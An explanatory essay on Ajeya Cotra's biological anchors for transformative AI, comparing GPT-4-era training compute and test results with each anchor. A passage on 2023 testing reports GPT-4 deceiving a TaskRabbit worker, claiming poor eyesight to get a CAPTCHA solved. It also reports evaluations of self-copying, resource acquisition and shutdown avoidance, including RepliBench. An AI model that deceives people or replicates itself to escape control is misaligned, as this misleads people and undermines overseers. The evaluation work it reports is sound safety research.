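# What GPT-4-era Models Show About the Individual Biological Anchors

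## The biological anchors and what each assumes

A biological anchor is a guess at how much computation it would take to train a very capable AI system, based on some quantity in nature, such as the computation one human brain does while growing up, or the computation all animal brains have done since the first nerve cells. The six anchors people usually mean come from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The draft is more than 200 pages long with its appendices. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote a summary called *Grokking Bioanchors*, largely because so few people seemed to have read the whole draft.

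Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns only effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a person. Cotra roughly quantifies the effect as an increase in economic growth of about tenfold, from around 3% a year to around 30%. She pictures either a system that could replace human workers across much of the economy or an automated scientist that could do the hardest parts of research.

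Her forecast centred on the 2050s. In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that this was no longer plausible. But the date also depended on other things, including the price of computing, how much companies would spend and how fast algorithms would improve, so it could be wrong even if an anchor was about right. GPT-4-era models, trained with roughly 1e25 to 1e26 operations, allow a more direct check of the anchors, provided it is clear what each one assumes.

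Cotra measures computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The notation 1e24 means 10 to the power 24, and an "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten. Her requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, with two to five years for researchers to design something suitable. Better algorithms lower the requirement. If a later method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation that 2020 algorithms would need, a run of 1e25 FLOP counts as 1e26 "2020-equivalent" FLOP. Anyone comparing a recent model with an anchor has to say whether they are using actual or 2020-equivalent FLOP.

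### One brain, one lifetime

Five of the six anchors rest on an estimate of how much a human brain computes. Joseph Carlsmith, then Cotra's colleague, did the groundwork in a study that he summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had also compared brains with hardware. Carlsmith explains that Open Philanthropy also wanted the number because the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it.

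The estimate starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 2 times per second, for a total of 1e13 to 2e15 signals per second. It is much harder to say how many FLOP it would take to reproduce the useful part of each signal, and no one has measured this. Cotra's central figure is 1e15 FLOP per second for the whole brain, with a wide range on either side.

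Cotra allows a billion seconds, about 32 years, for a person to develop from infancy to peak productivity. Over that time, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second would use 1e15 × 1e9 = 1e24 FLOP. This raw lifetime figure is surprisingly small. In 2019 DeepMind had already used about 1e23 FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, on AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II.

Cotra thought 1e24 FLOP would be too little and raised the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, partly because machines learn from far more experience than people do. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft. Evolution may also have built a good deal into babies, such as a feel for faces or for how objects move, that a network would have to learn from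 scratch.

Cotra also relied on an analogy with manufacturing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the project, had found that human artefacts tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts on energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the cost of making them. Training a model looks more like making something than like running it. The size of Cotra's shift is somewhat arbitrary, as she says herself, but her reasons for making one are easy to understand.

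The shift puts the median at about 1e27 FLOP, and a further adjustment raises it to 1e28. Cotra reasoned that if a run of AlphaStar's size, or even a few hundred times larger, could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have done it already, or would at least be making a lot of money from something close to it. So she set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero, discounted values between 1e23 and 1e27 on a sliding scale, and left higher values unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other four anchors lost less than 5% each.

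The lifetime anchor doesn't fix the size of the model. Cotra saw two ways the anchor could be right. A large, brain-sized model might learn from far less data than existing trends suggested. Or a much smaller model might be enough, running on about 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second with a similar number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, often compared to synapses), if it could learn from quick feedback. She thought the small model quite unlikely, since it would mean human engineers had designed something much more efficient than the brain.

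### The cost of training a brain-sized network

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of Cotra's weight between them, and they work differently. Here she doesn't count up any computation that took place in nature. She asks what it would cost to train an artificial network of roughly the brain's size, going by how training costs have behaved for smaller networks. The formula is

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

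F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the model's running time that corresponds to one second of human thought. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process the three or four words a person reads in a second, even if that is only a few milliseconds. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model has to learn from, where α is about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. Later scaling experiments found that the data needed grows nearly in proportion to parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each data point.

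To get F, Cotra multiplies the brain's 1e15 FLOP per second by ten, because she thinks the architectures of 2020 were probably somewhat worse than nature's. She then derives P from F. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model that talks, reads and reacts at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second. A model running on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centres her estimate on 3e14, which is within the range for the number of synapses in a brain.

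The short-horizon case has a median H of 32 seconds, and she uses a K of 1,700 in a worked example. Raising the parameter count, 3e14, to the power 0.8 gives about 3.8e11, and multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter. Each subjective second takes 1e16 FLOP, so training requires 6.5e30 FLOP for every second of horizon, or about 2e32 FLOP for 32 seconds.

Cotra's own median for this anchor is 1e31, about twenty times lower. She gave each input a probability distribution, sampled from all of them and took the median of the results, which need not equal the product of the inputs' central values. A factor of twenty matters less here than in most calculations, because the plausible values for a single anchor span many orders of magnitude, but it is a good reason not to rely on the second digit of any figure.

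The formula's result also depends heavily on the size of the model. For the small model from the lifetime discussion, with 1e12 parameters, 1e12 FLOP per subjective second and a ten-second horizon, it gives about 7e25 FLOP. That is more than five orders of magnitude below the short-horizon median and within the lifetime anchor's range. A small model that learns from quick feedback therefore fits both anchors, because it is trained the way the short-horizon anchor assumes, using an amount of compute the lifetime anchor predicts.

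Cotra left the computation needed to run the model's learning environment out of the formula. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum discussion of her work, mentions this omission. She expected that environments would still need little computation compared with the models acting in them.

### Effective horizon length

Effective horizon length is how much experience a model must process in training to get one useful signal of whether it did better. Cotra felt least sure of this input. She thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, a range of more than seven orders of magnitude.

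A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback on each guess immediately. One second of reading yields several training signals, so the model's horizon, the time it takes to get one signal, is about a second or less. A model trained to run a shop, with feedback only on whether the month's profit rose, has a horizon of a month, or about 2.6 million seconds. If a brain-sized model needs 6.5e14 signals in either case, training takes 6.5e30 FLOP for word prediction at a one-second horizon and about 1.7e37 FLOP for running the shop.

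The horizon H is a multiplier in the formula, so a horizon 1,000 times longer requires 1,000 times more compute. The three neural network anchors share one model size and one data requirement, and differ only in H. Cotra divided the horizons into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000. The short band runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes, the medium band from there to about 12 days, and the long band from 12 days to 32 years. (She prints 8.8 hours as the start of the long band. This must be a slip, since 8.8 hours is the middle of the medium one.) With the central values above, the required compute rises from 2e32 to 2e35 to 2e38 FLOP across the three bands. Her published medians rise faster, by a factor of about 3,000 at each step, presumably because they are rounded values read from simulated distributions.

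The horizon is easy to confuse with the length of the task, but the two can be very different. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system learned to play it well with a horizon of around 2 minutes, because it was so good at fast combat that its mediocre long-range strategy hardly mattered. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's work by Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, gives the example of an essay. A model that has had a million tries at "write a good next sentence" might produce a long essay one sentence at a time, without ever being trained on whole essays.

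Cotra's argument for long horizons starts with her view that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training method, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples, is nowhere near that efficient, so researchers would probably have to train a model to become a good learner, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar with animals, and it got feedback about once per generation, every few months or years. If it takes months to tell a good learner from a slightly better one, then H is measured in months.

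Cotra applied this to a small case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, in a few hours of play. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and about 3e9 parameters, which puts the model between a bee and a mouse. The formula gives 2e25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices, and she took this to explain why no one had trained such a model yet. (Her printed calculation has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the total only works with 3e9.) That much compute is in the range of GPT-4-era training runs, although those runs used a very different kind of training.

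But she also listed many ways the horizon might shrink. People can reward a model immediately for steps that usually help later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. What it learns on short problems may also apply to long ones, as the rules of addition do. And the long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from a few examples.

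How these would balance out depends on how much of the training must use long episodes. On one view, almost all the difficulty lies in learning to predict what comes next, so the remaining training takes little compute and the effective horizon stays short. On another, perhaps 1% or 10% of the data must consist of months-long episodes, which then account for most of the compute. Cotra also tried a version in which a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next one up, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. No evidence in 2020 could determine q, and most of the gap between the short and long anchors comes from this kind of unknown.

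Technical reviewers told Karnofsky that this was the most contentious part of the analysis, and some thought it too conservative. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* raises the more basic question of whether anyone can use the idea in practice, since nobody can tell what a job's effective horizon is by looking at the job.

### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula with a far smaller P. A human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes of information and specifies a brain that can learn almost anything, so researchers may need to search only over something of that size. Cotra keeps F at 1e16, sets P at 7.5e8, and assumes horizons between 1 and 32 years, typically about 5, because evolution's feedback came once per generation. The resulting median is 3e33 FLOP.

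Such a network would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, whereas ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. Cotra was quite sceptical that anyone could design one soon. She preferred a looser reading, in which the network is an ordinary large one and the genome gives only a rough indication of how much of its training has to be long-horizon, but she remained "somewhat skeptical on net".

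The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history, instead of using the formula. Nervous systems have existed for about 6e8 years, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 1e4 FLOP per second, and that around 1e21 were alive at any time. Together they would perform 1e25 FLOP per second, or 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. (The 7 billion humans alive when she was writing would perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms.) Like the lifetime anchor, this one doesn't specify a model size or a horizon. It assumes that human-designed training is hardly any more efficient than natural selection, which many readers, including Karnofsky, consider very conservative.

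### Weights, and one set of figures

Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being roughly right about the true compute requirement. She treated the long-horizon network as the naive default, and put about 80% on that much compute or less being enough. She reserved a final 10% for the possibility that even evolution's total compute would not be enough.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Assumed model size | Assumed horizon | Weight |
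|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | Not fixed | Not fixed | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 3e14 parameters | 1 second to 17 minutes (median 32 seconds) | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 7.5e8 parameters | 1 to 32 years (typically 5) | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 3e14 parameters | 17 minutes to 12 days (median 8.8 hours) | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 3e14 parameters | 12 days to 32 years (median 1 year) | 15% |
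| Evolution | 1e41 | Not fixed | Not fixed | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | – | – | 10% |

Other accounts give different numbers. For the lifetime anchor, this is because Cotra has three figures: the raw 1e24, 1e27 after allowing for inefficient machines, and 1e28 after discounting the possibilities that require the least compute. A writer who doesn't say which figure they are using can make the anchor look up to 10,000 times easier or harder to reach. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in a textbook by a French AI safety centre, doesn't clearly separate these figures. Its illustrative calculation, with 86 billion neurons at 1,000 operations per second each, gives about 9e22 over 32 years, and the text then moves straight on to 1e27.

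CeSIA gives 1e32, 1e34 and 1e37 for the neural network anchors. The first is higher than Cotra's figure and the other two are lower, so no single adjustment can explain the differences. Someone may have read the values off a graph. CeSIA also swaps the weights for the short and long anchors, giving them 15% and 20% respectively. Some accounts put the evolution anchor at 1e45, but Cotra's multiplication gives 1e41 and her later correction has a median of about zero orders of magnitude, so her method doesn't lead to the higher number.

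The medians in the table are Cotra's, and the lifetime figure includes both adjustments. Without accounting for better algorithms, a run of 1e26 FLOP falls short of the lifetime median by a factor of 100, the short-horizon median by a factor of 100,000 and the evolution median by a factor of 1e15.

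## What GPT-4 could do, and which anchors that fits

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after a training run that Epoch AI estimates used about 2e25 FLOP. The model passed a simulated bar exam, and many people took results like that as a sign that transformative AI was closer than they had thought. Whether the results should change anyone's view of the anchors depends on what each anchor implies about a run of that size. Each anchor gives an amount of compute that would probably be enough for transformative AI, but none shows what a model can do with a hundredth or a millionth of that amount.

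If the lifetime anchor is right, a training run of 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP is only two or three orders of magnitude below the median requirement, and the range around that median is wide. As a rough expectation, a model trained with that much compute would already be good at many things and show at least some ability to carry out a plan over days or weeks, because there isn't much compute left in which that ability could appear.

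By the short-horizon anchor, the same training run used five or six orders of magnitude too little compute. That is only enough to train a network a few hundred times smaller than the one Cotra thought necessary. Such a network should do well at whatever it can practise with immediate feedback, and its size should be its main limitation.

The medium and long anchors assume the same network, so they are consistent with the same skill at short tasks. But on these anchors, practice at short tasks doesn't teach a model to handle long ones, and learning those takes thousands or millions of times more compute. One would therefore expect a model that is good at answering questions and poor at projects. The genome and evolution medians are so far above GPT-4's training compute that they give almost no guidance, although the genome anchor's year-long horizons also suggest a model that is better at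 short tasks than long ones.

A high exam score is therefore compatible with every anchor. It would favor one anchor over another only if it were more probable under that anchor.

### The 2022 exchange

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, made this point in 2022 on *rohinmshah's Shortform*, his page of short posts on LessWrong. Google had just announced PaLM, a large language model, and DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. People kept asking Shah why such results didn't shorten his timelines. In what he called an "unfair rant", he asked how they could know which way his timelines should move when they didn't know what he had expected. If he had already expected steady progress, changing his forecast at every step would count the same progress twice.

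Carlsmith, who did the groundwork for Cotra's brain estimate, later wrote an essay about the same mistake, arguing that people who can predict that next year's models will make them more worried should be more worried now. He also thinks applying this rule takes a lot of judgement, which seems right, since few people write down their predictions in enough detail to check them.

Shah did give an example of a result that had changed his thinking. OpenAI's Dota system had learned to play well with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts a model according to its score. He had expected such long games to need new methods for breaking a goal into smaller ones. He immediately started looking for a new explanation, but took more than a year to find one he liked.

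One commenter answered that the weights on the anchors can change even for someone who accepts Cotra's framework. This commenter no longer believed in her discount on the low end of the lifetime anchor, because PaLM was remarkable enough to suggest that a better training method might have got much further with the same data and compute, and because models had begun to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Someone else, apparently Shah, replied that bees can also learn from a few examples, so this ability isn't much of a sign that a model is close to a person. He ignored the genome anchor, had little faith in the lifetime and evolution anchors, and thought the neural network anchors had the best structure.

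Another commenter asked what evidence would separate the lifetime anchor from the rest. Someone who favours the longer horizons also expects models to become excellent at short tasks soon, but expects long-term planning to take a good while longer because models don't learn it automatically by mastering short tasks. The commenter thought people with very short timelines often imagine that the only alternative is another "AI winter", a period in which progress stalls. Higher scores on more kinds of short task, or better results from clever prompting, fit both the lifetime anchor and the longer horizons. The evidence would favour the lifetime anchor only if models generalised from shorter to longer tasks with unexpectedly little extra training.

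This test is good in principle but awkward to apply, as the commenter admitted. Cotra's longer-horizon anchors also allow for some generalisation from short tasks to long ones, so an observer would have to find more generalisation than those anchors imply, and nobody had worked out how much they imply.

The commenter had seen two arguments for the lifetime anchor. One was that a model could be dangerous with short-term skills alone, for example if it were superhuman at persuasion. That may be true, but it concerns the dangers of narrow systems, not how much compute a system needs to match people at long-term planning. The other was that a model at human level on a broad enough test of knowledge and comprehension could sustain a train of thought, and so plan over long periods as people do. The commenter objected that this was "fiction", or at least that no one had yet seen evidence for it.

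One person who replied went further and doubted that a model with a continuous train of thought would be comparable to a human. They would have been "pretty surprised" if chains of reasoning, in models from 2022 or from five years later, led to high-quality new scientific papers, even in fields that need no experiments. That doubt now looks wrong, since models that reason at length have found new mathematical proofs. But developers trained those models to reason at length, so the proofs are not clear evidence that the ability appears without such training.

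### Would evolution have missed it?

The commenter who proposed the test also gave a reason to doubt the lifetime anchor before any new results came in. If a fairly small network could become a general long-term planner with modest training, evolution could easily have made bees and mice into general planners, but it didn't. Human engineers aren't usually much better than evolution at designing things, so AI would be a glaring exception if the lifetime anchor were right.

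The commenter granted one possible reply, that AI might be a case where engineers can beat evolution. Another participant thought that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters, might be a better learning algorithm than anything that can run on biological hardware. Language models also train on a far wider variety of material than any animal meets, which might help them generalise more from each unit of compute. Even a mouse with an excellent learning algorithm would have only a couple of years of mouse life to learn from.

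The argument from evolution also applies only to the small-model version of the lifetime anchor. The other version assumes a brain-sized model that needs little data, and evolution produced one in humans. Bees and mice are therefore a reason to doubt that a small model is enough. GPT-4-era models are small in this sense, because they have far fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses.

### Exams, errands and blocks in 2023

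The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the model's scores on a long list of exams written for people. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213. OpenAI placed these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles. GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the entrance exam for law schools, and about the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, an exam for graduate schools.

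The bar exam percentile was too high. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, showed that the comparison relied on a February sitting, when many of the candidates have already failed once. He estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers, and about the 42nd on the essays. GPT-4 still passed, and did far better than GPT-3.5.

The same OpenAI report had some very poor results. On the AMC 10, a multiple-choice mathematics contest for school pupils, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, the average score from random guessing. Its rating in Codeforces programming contests was in the bottom 5%. These problems don't take long compared with the tasks in a job, but each requires several dependent steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer.

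Before GPT-4's release, ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR, tested whether early versions of the model could get money and computing power, copy themselves to new servers and avoid being shut down. The testers let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The component tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and running a phishing attack against a particular person. GPT-4 could do some of the component tasks. With a tester's help, it persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But ARC Evals found it ineffective at the whole task.

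Later in 2023, the group published a fuller trial, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato, Du and colleagues). They built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, though they made some progress on others. The researchers hadn't trained the models for this kind of work and had used basic software to connect them to their tools, so the results probably understate what GPT-4 could have done with more development. METR later estimated GPT-4's task time horizon at only a few minutes.

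The numbers for planning are cleaner. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) used puzzles in which a program can check every plan. The best known is Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about 35% of 600 such problems, most of which involved only a handful of blocks. When the researchers gave 50 people a problem of this kind, 78% solved it. When they replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones but kept the rules the same, GPT-4's success rate fell below 5%. Much of its success on the ordinary version therefore probably came from familiarity with puzzles about blocks.

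Later models have done far better on all three kinds of test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it that month, and it solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of a set of larger problems, which needed plans of 20 steps or more. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a much harder contest than the AMC 10. Professional exams like those GPT-4 took no longer distinguish between leading models.

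In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench*, a successor to the autonomy trial. It divides the task of a model copying itself into 20 families of smaller tasks. The best model the institute tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of the families, counting the best of ten attempts. It could rent servers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably. Agents released since then have completed much longer tasks, so GPT-4's failures show only what models couldn't do in 2023.

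### How far the weights move

GPT-4 answered questions well but did poorly on anything that needed many dependent steps, which looks most like what we would expect under the medium- and long-horizon anchors. However, a Blocksworld problem takes a person only a minute or two, so GPT-4 should have done better on these problems if it had mastered all short tasks. Its failures are also consistent with the short-horizon anchor, under which GPT-4 was far too small, since a small network might well lose track of a long plan. They are even consistent with the lifetime anchor, since OpenAI had given GPT-4 very little practice at long tasks, and a different training method might have got more from the same compute.

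A worked example shows how little this evidence changes the anchors' weights. Under Bayes' rule, each anchor's new weight is Cotra's original weight multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that anchor is right, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. The probabilities used here are made up for illustration, since the anchors don't provide any.

Suppose GPT-4's exam results had an 80% chance of occurring if the lifetime anchor is right, 70% if the short-horizon anchor is right, and 60% otherwise. Multiplying the lifetime anchor's weight of 0.05 by 0.8 gives 0.04. The products for all the anchors add up to 0.63, so the exam results raise the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to about 6% (0.04 divided by 0.63).

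Suppose the test had been whether GPT-4 could reliably complete projects that take people weeks, after hardly any training on long tasks. Assume the chance of success is 40% on the lifetime anchor, 20% on the short-horizon anchor, 4% on the medium-horizon anchor and 2% on each of the others. The last two columns of the table combine the exam results with failure or success on this test, assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent given an anchor.

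| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Chance of the exam results | Chance of success at long projects | Weight after exams | After exams and failure | After exams and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 80% | 40% | 6% | 4% | 28% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 70% | 20% | 22% | 20% | 49% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 60% | 4% | 29% | 30% | 13% |
| Genome, long-horizon network, evolution and "more than any anchor" | 45% | 60% | 2% | 43% | 46% | 10% |

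The failure column resembles what happened in 2023, and its weights are almost identical to Cotra's original ones. On these numbers, someone who had accepted her weights in 2020 had no reason to change them much after GPT-4, even though the model was impressive. If GPT-4 had succeeded at long projects, the lifetime anchor's weight would have risen more than fivefold, and the two anchors that require the least compute would have held over three quarters of the total weight.

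Other people would choose different numbers, but the exam results are hard to turn into strong evidence. If the results have a 30% chance instead of 60% under the medium-horizon anchor and those that require more compute, the probability of the lifetime anchor still rises only to about 10%. A much larger increase would require believing that the longer-horizon anchors practically ruled out a model that passes the bar exam, which the 2022 commenters who favoured those anchors did not believe.

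The commenter's test compared the lifetime anchor with all the others together. The 2022 exchange overlooked that the short-horizon anchor also assumes that models can generalise from short tasks to long ones with little extra training. In the table's success column, the short-horizon anchor ends up with the most weight because it starts with four times as much as the lifetime anchor. Telling the two anchors apart requires evidence about whether a model far smaller than a brain can do the work. Models did learn to handle longer tasks in 2025 and 2026, so the update that matters now depends on how much extra training this took.

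### Yudkowsky's objection

All of this assumes that the anchors are sensible hypotheses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that they are not. Scott Alexander describes the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra's draft gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner but offered few numbers, though he had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

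Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computation a process uses depends on how the process works. Evolution searched blindly, by mutation and selection, and brains run on slow, noisy cells. AI developers use neither method, so he argued that a quantity from biology can't be converted into a requirement for AI. He thought allowing for better algorithms didn't solve the problem, because he expected developers to find a different approach that uses computing power differently, rather than run the same basic approach more efficiently. He pointed to Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by around 2010. Human-level AI had not been developed by then, even though the hardware was available on time.

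Karnofsky replied later that month. He said the biological anchors influenced his thinking about timelines more than anything except his trust in other people's views, and he thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra hadn't made. She had asked how much compute would be enough to build transformative AI if developers found nothing cleverer than scaling up the methods of 2020, but she hadn't claimed they would build it that way. In his earlier summary of her work, Karnofsky had said it was hard to rule out developers finding a far more efficient approach than this "brute-force" one.

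On this reading, an anchor is closer to a generous upper limit than to a prediction. Others in the debate defended it similarly, arguing that if some enormous amount of compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms, good engineering and the right data, it is worth asking how much, and biology offers at least a starting point. One commenter added that DeepMind was partly reverse-engineering the brain. The brain's efficiency is relevant to the extent that developers end up copying its design, however they arrive at it.

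Karnofsky's reply defends the framework but makes it harder to disprove. A capable model that needed little compute would have counted against a prediction, but it is compatible with any upper limit above the compute it used. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, looking back from 2026, Alexander credits Cotra with getting the importance of scale right and finds that most of her assumptions held up better than her challengers' did. But her dates were too late, as Yudkowsky had thought they would be.

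Yudkowsky's objection also applies most strongly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their compute totals directly from nature. The neural network anchors take the size of the network from biology, but their data requirement comes from experience with artificial networks, which is a good reason to prefer them. If Yudkowsky is right, the table needs another row for the possibility that the brain's numbers are irrelevant and much less compute is enough. Success at long projects would raise the probability of both that row and the lifetime anchor without distinguishing between them, so even the ideal test result would be weaker evidence for the lifetime anchor than 28% suggests.

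In the discussion under his reply, Karnofsky said he found a different objection stronger than Yudkowsky's. A commenter had argued that people are poor evidence that a machine can learn from little data, because an infant's brain is already set up to learn from childhood experience and a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-4, is not. Karnofsky agreed, and thought a shortage of suitable data and training environments could plausibly be a major obstacle. He kept his estimates anyway, because he expected developers to work on data once they had plenty of compute. GPT-4's mixed record is what one would expect if he was right about the obstacle, because the internet has many questions with answers but very few complete records of how someone carried out a month's work.

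## GPT-4-class training runs compared with the human brain

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computation its training took, citing competition and safety in its technical report. Any comparison with a brain therefore relies on outside estimates and a leak.

Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP and grades the precision of each compute estimate. It estimates 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, based on the hardware OpenAI used and how long the training ran. In July 2023, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, published what it presented as inside information about the model. It reported that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters and that OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats, since the model went through the text twice and the code four times.

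The leak also describes GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts", a network divided into sections, in which a small component sends each token through only two, so only about 280 billion parameters are active for any one token. The total parameter count limits how much the network can store, while the active count determines how much computation it performs.

Google has published neither a parameter count nor a token count for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its rival to GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training the model took 5.0e25 FLOP, based on what is known about the hardware and an inference from the model's test scores. When Epoch used test scores to infer compute for models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training compute is much easier to estimate for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published both counts.

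| Model | Training FLOP | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1e25, estimated | 1.8e12, leaked | 2.8e11, leaked | 1.3e13, leaked |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0e25, estimated | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8e25, disclosed | 4.05e11, disclosed | 4.05e11, disclosed | 1.56e13, disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5e26, estimated (speculative) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
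| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6e26, estimated | 3e12, disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5e26, estimated | 3e12, disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

The two Grok models come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Musk publicly stated their parameter count. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The largest actual run may well be bigger, since Epoch projected about 30 models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and developers often don't publish their figures.

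### Six FLOP per parameter per token

A simple rule connects the columns of the table:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

When a network processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass through the network to work out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the first pass, or 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

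For GPT-4 the rule gives 6 × 2.8e11 × 1.3e13 = 2.2e25 FLOP, very close to Epoch's estimate. Using total instead of active parameters would give 1.4e26 FLOP, more than six times too much. The match is less reassuring because the hardware figures behind Epoch's estimate probably come partly from the same leak.

Llama allows a better check. The rule gives 3.8e25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure, though Meta may have used the same rule. But Meta also reported about 31 million chip-hours at roughly 4e14 FLOP per second per chip, which gives 4.4e25 FLOP. That is close enough, since restarts and other overheads would have taken some of the time.

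The rule works less well for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task, and generating a token takes only 2 FLOP per active parameter.

### Total computation

GPT-4's training run used about 20 times Cotra's raw lifetime figure of 1e24 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B's about 40 times, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's about 50 times and Grok 4's about 500 times. None of these runs reached the adjusted figure of 1e27 FLOP or the final median of 1e28. GPT-4 used about a fiftieth of the first and a five-hundredth of the second, while Grok 4 used half of the first and a twentieth of the second.

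All of these ratios depend on the estimate of the brain's computing power. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. He thought 1e15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, but plausible figures ran from about 1e13 to 1e17. GPT-4's training amounts to 2,000 lifetimes at the low end of that range and a fifth of a lifetime at the high end.

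Developers have therefore passed the low end of the lifetime anchor, on Cotra's central estimate of the brain's computing power, without producing transformative AI. The anchor implied a large chance of success for a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion, and in 2020 Cotra had to discount this range without a direct test. Companies have since paid for runs in that range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.6e25 FLOP. Runs like this produced valuable products, but not economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

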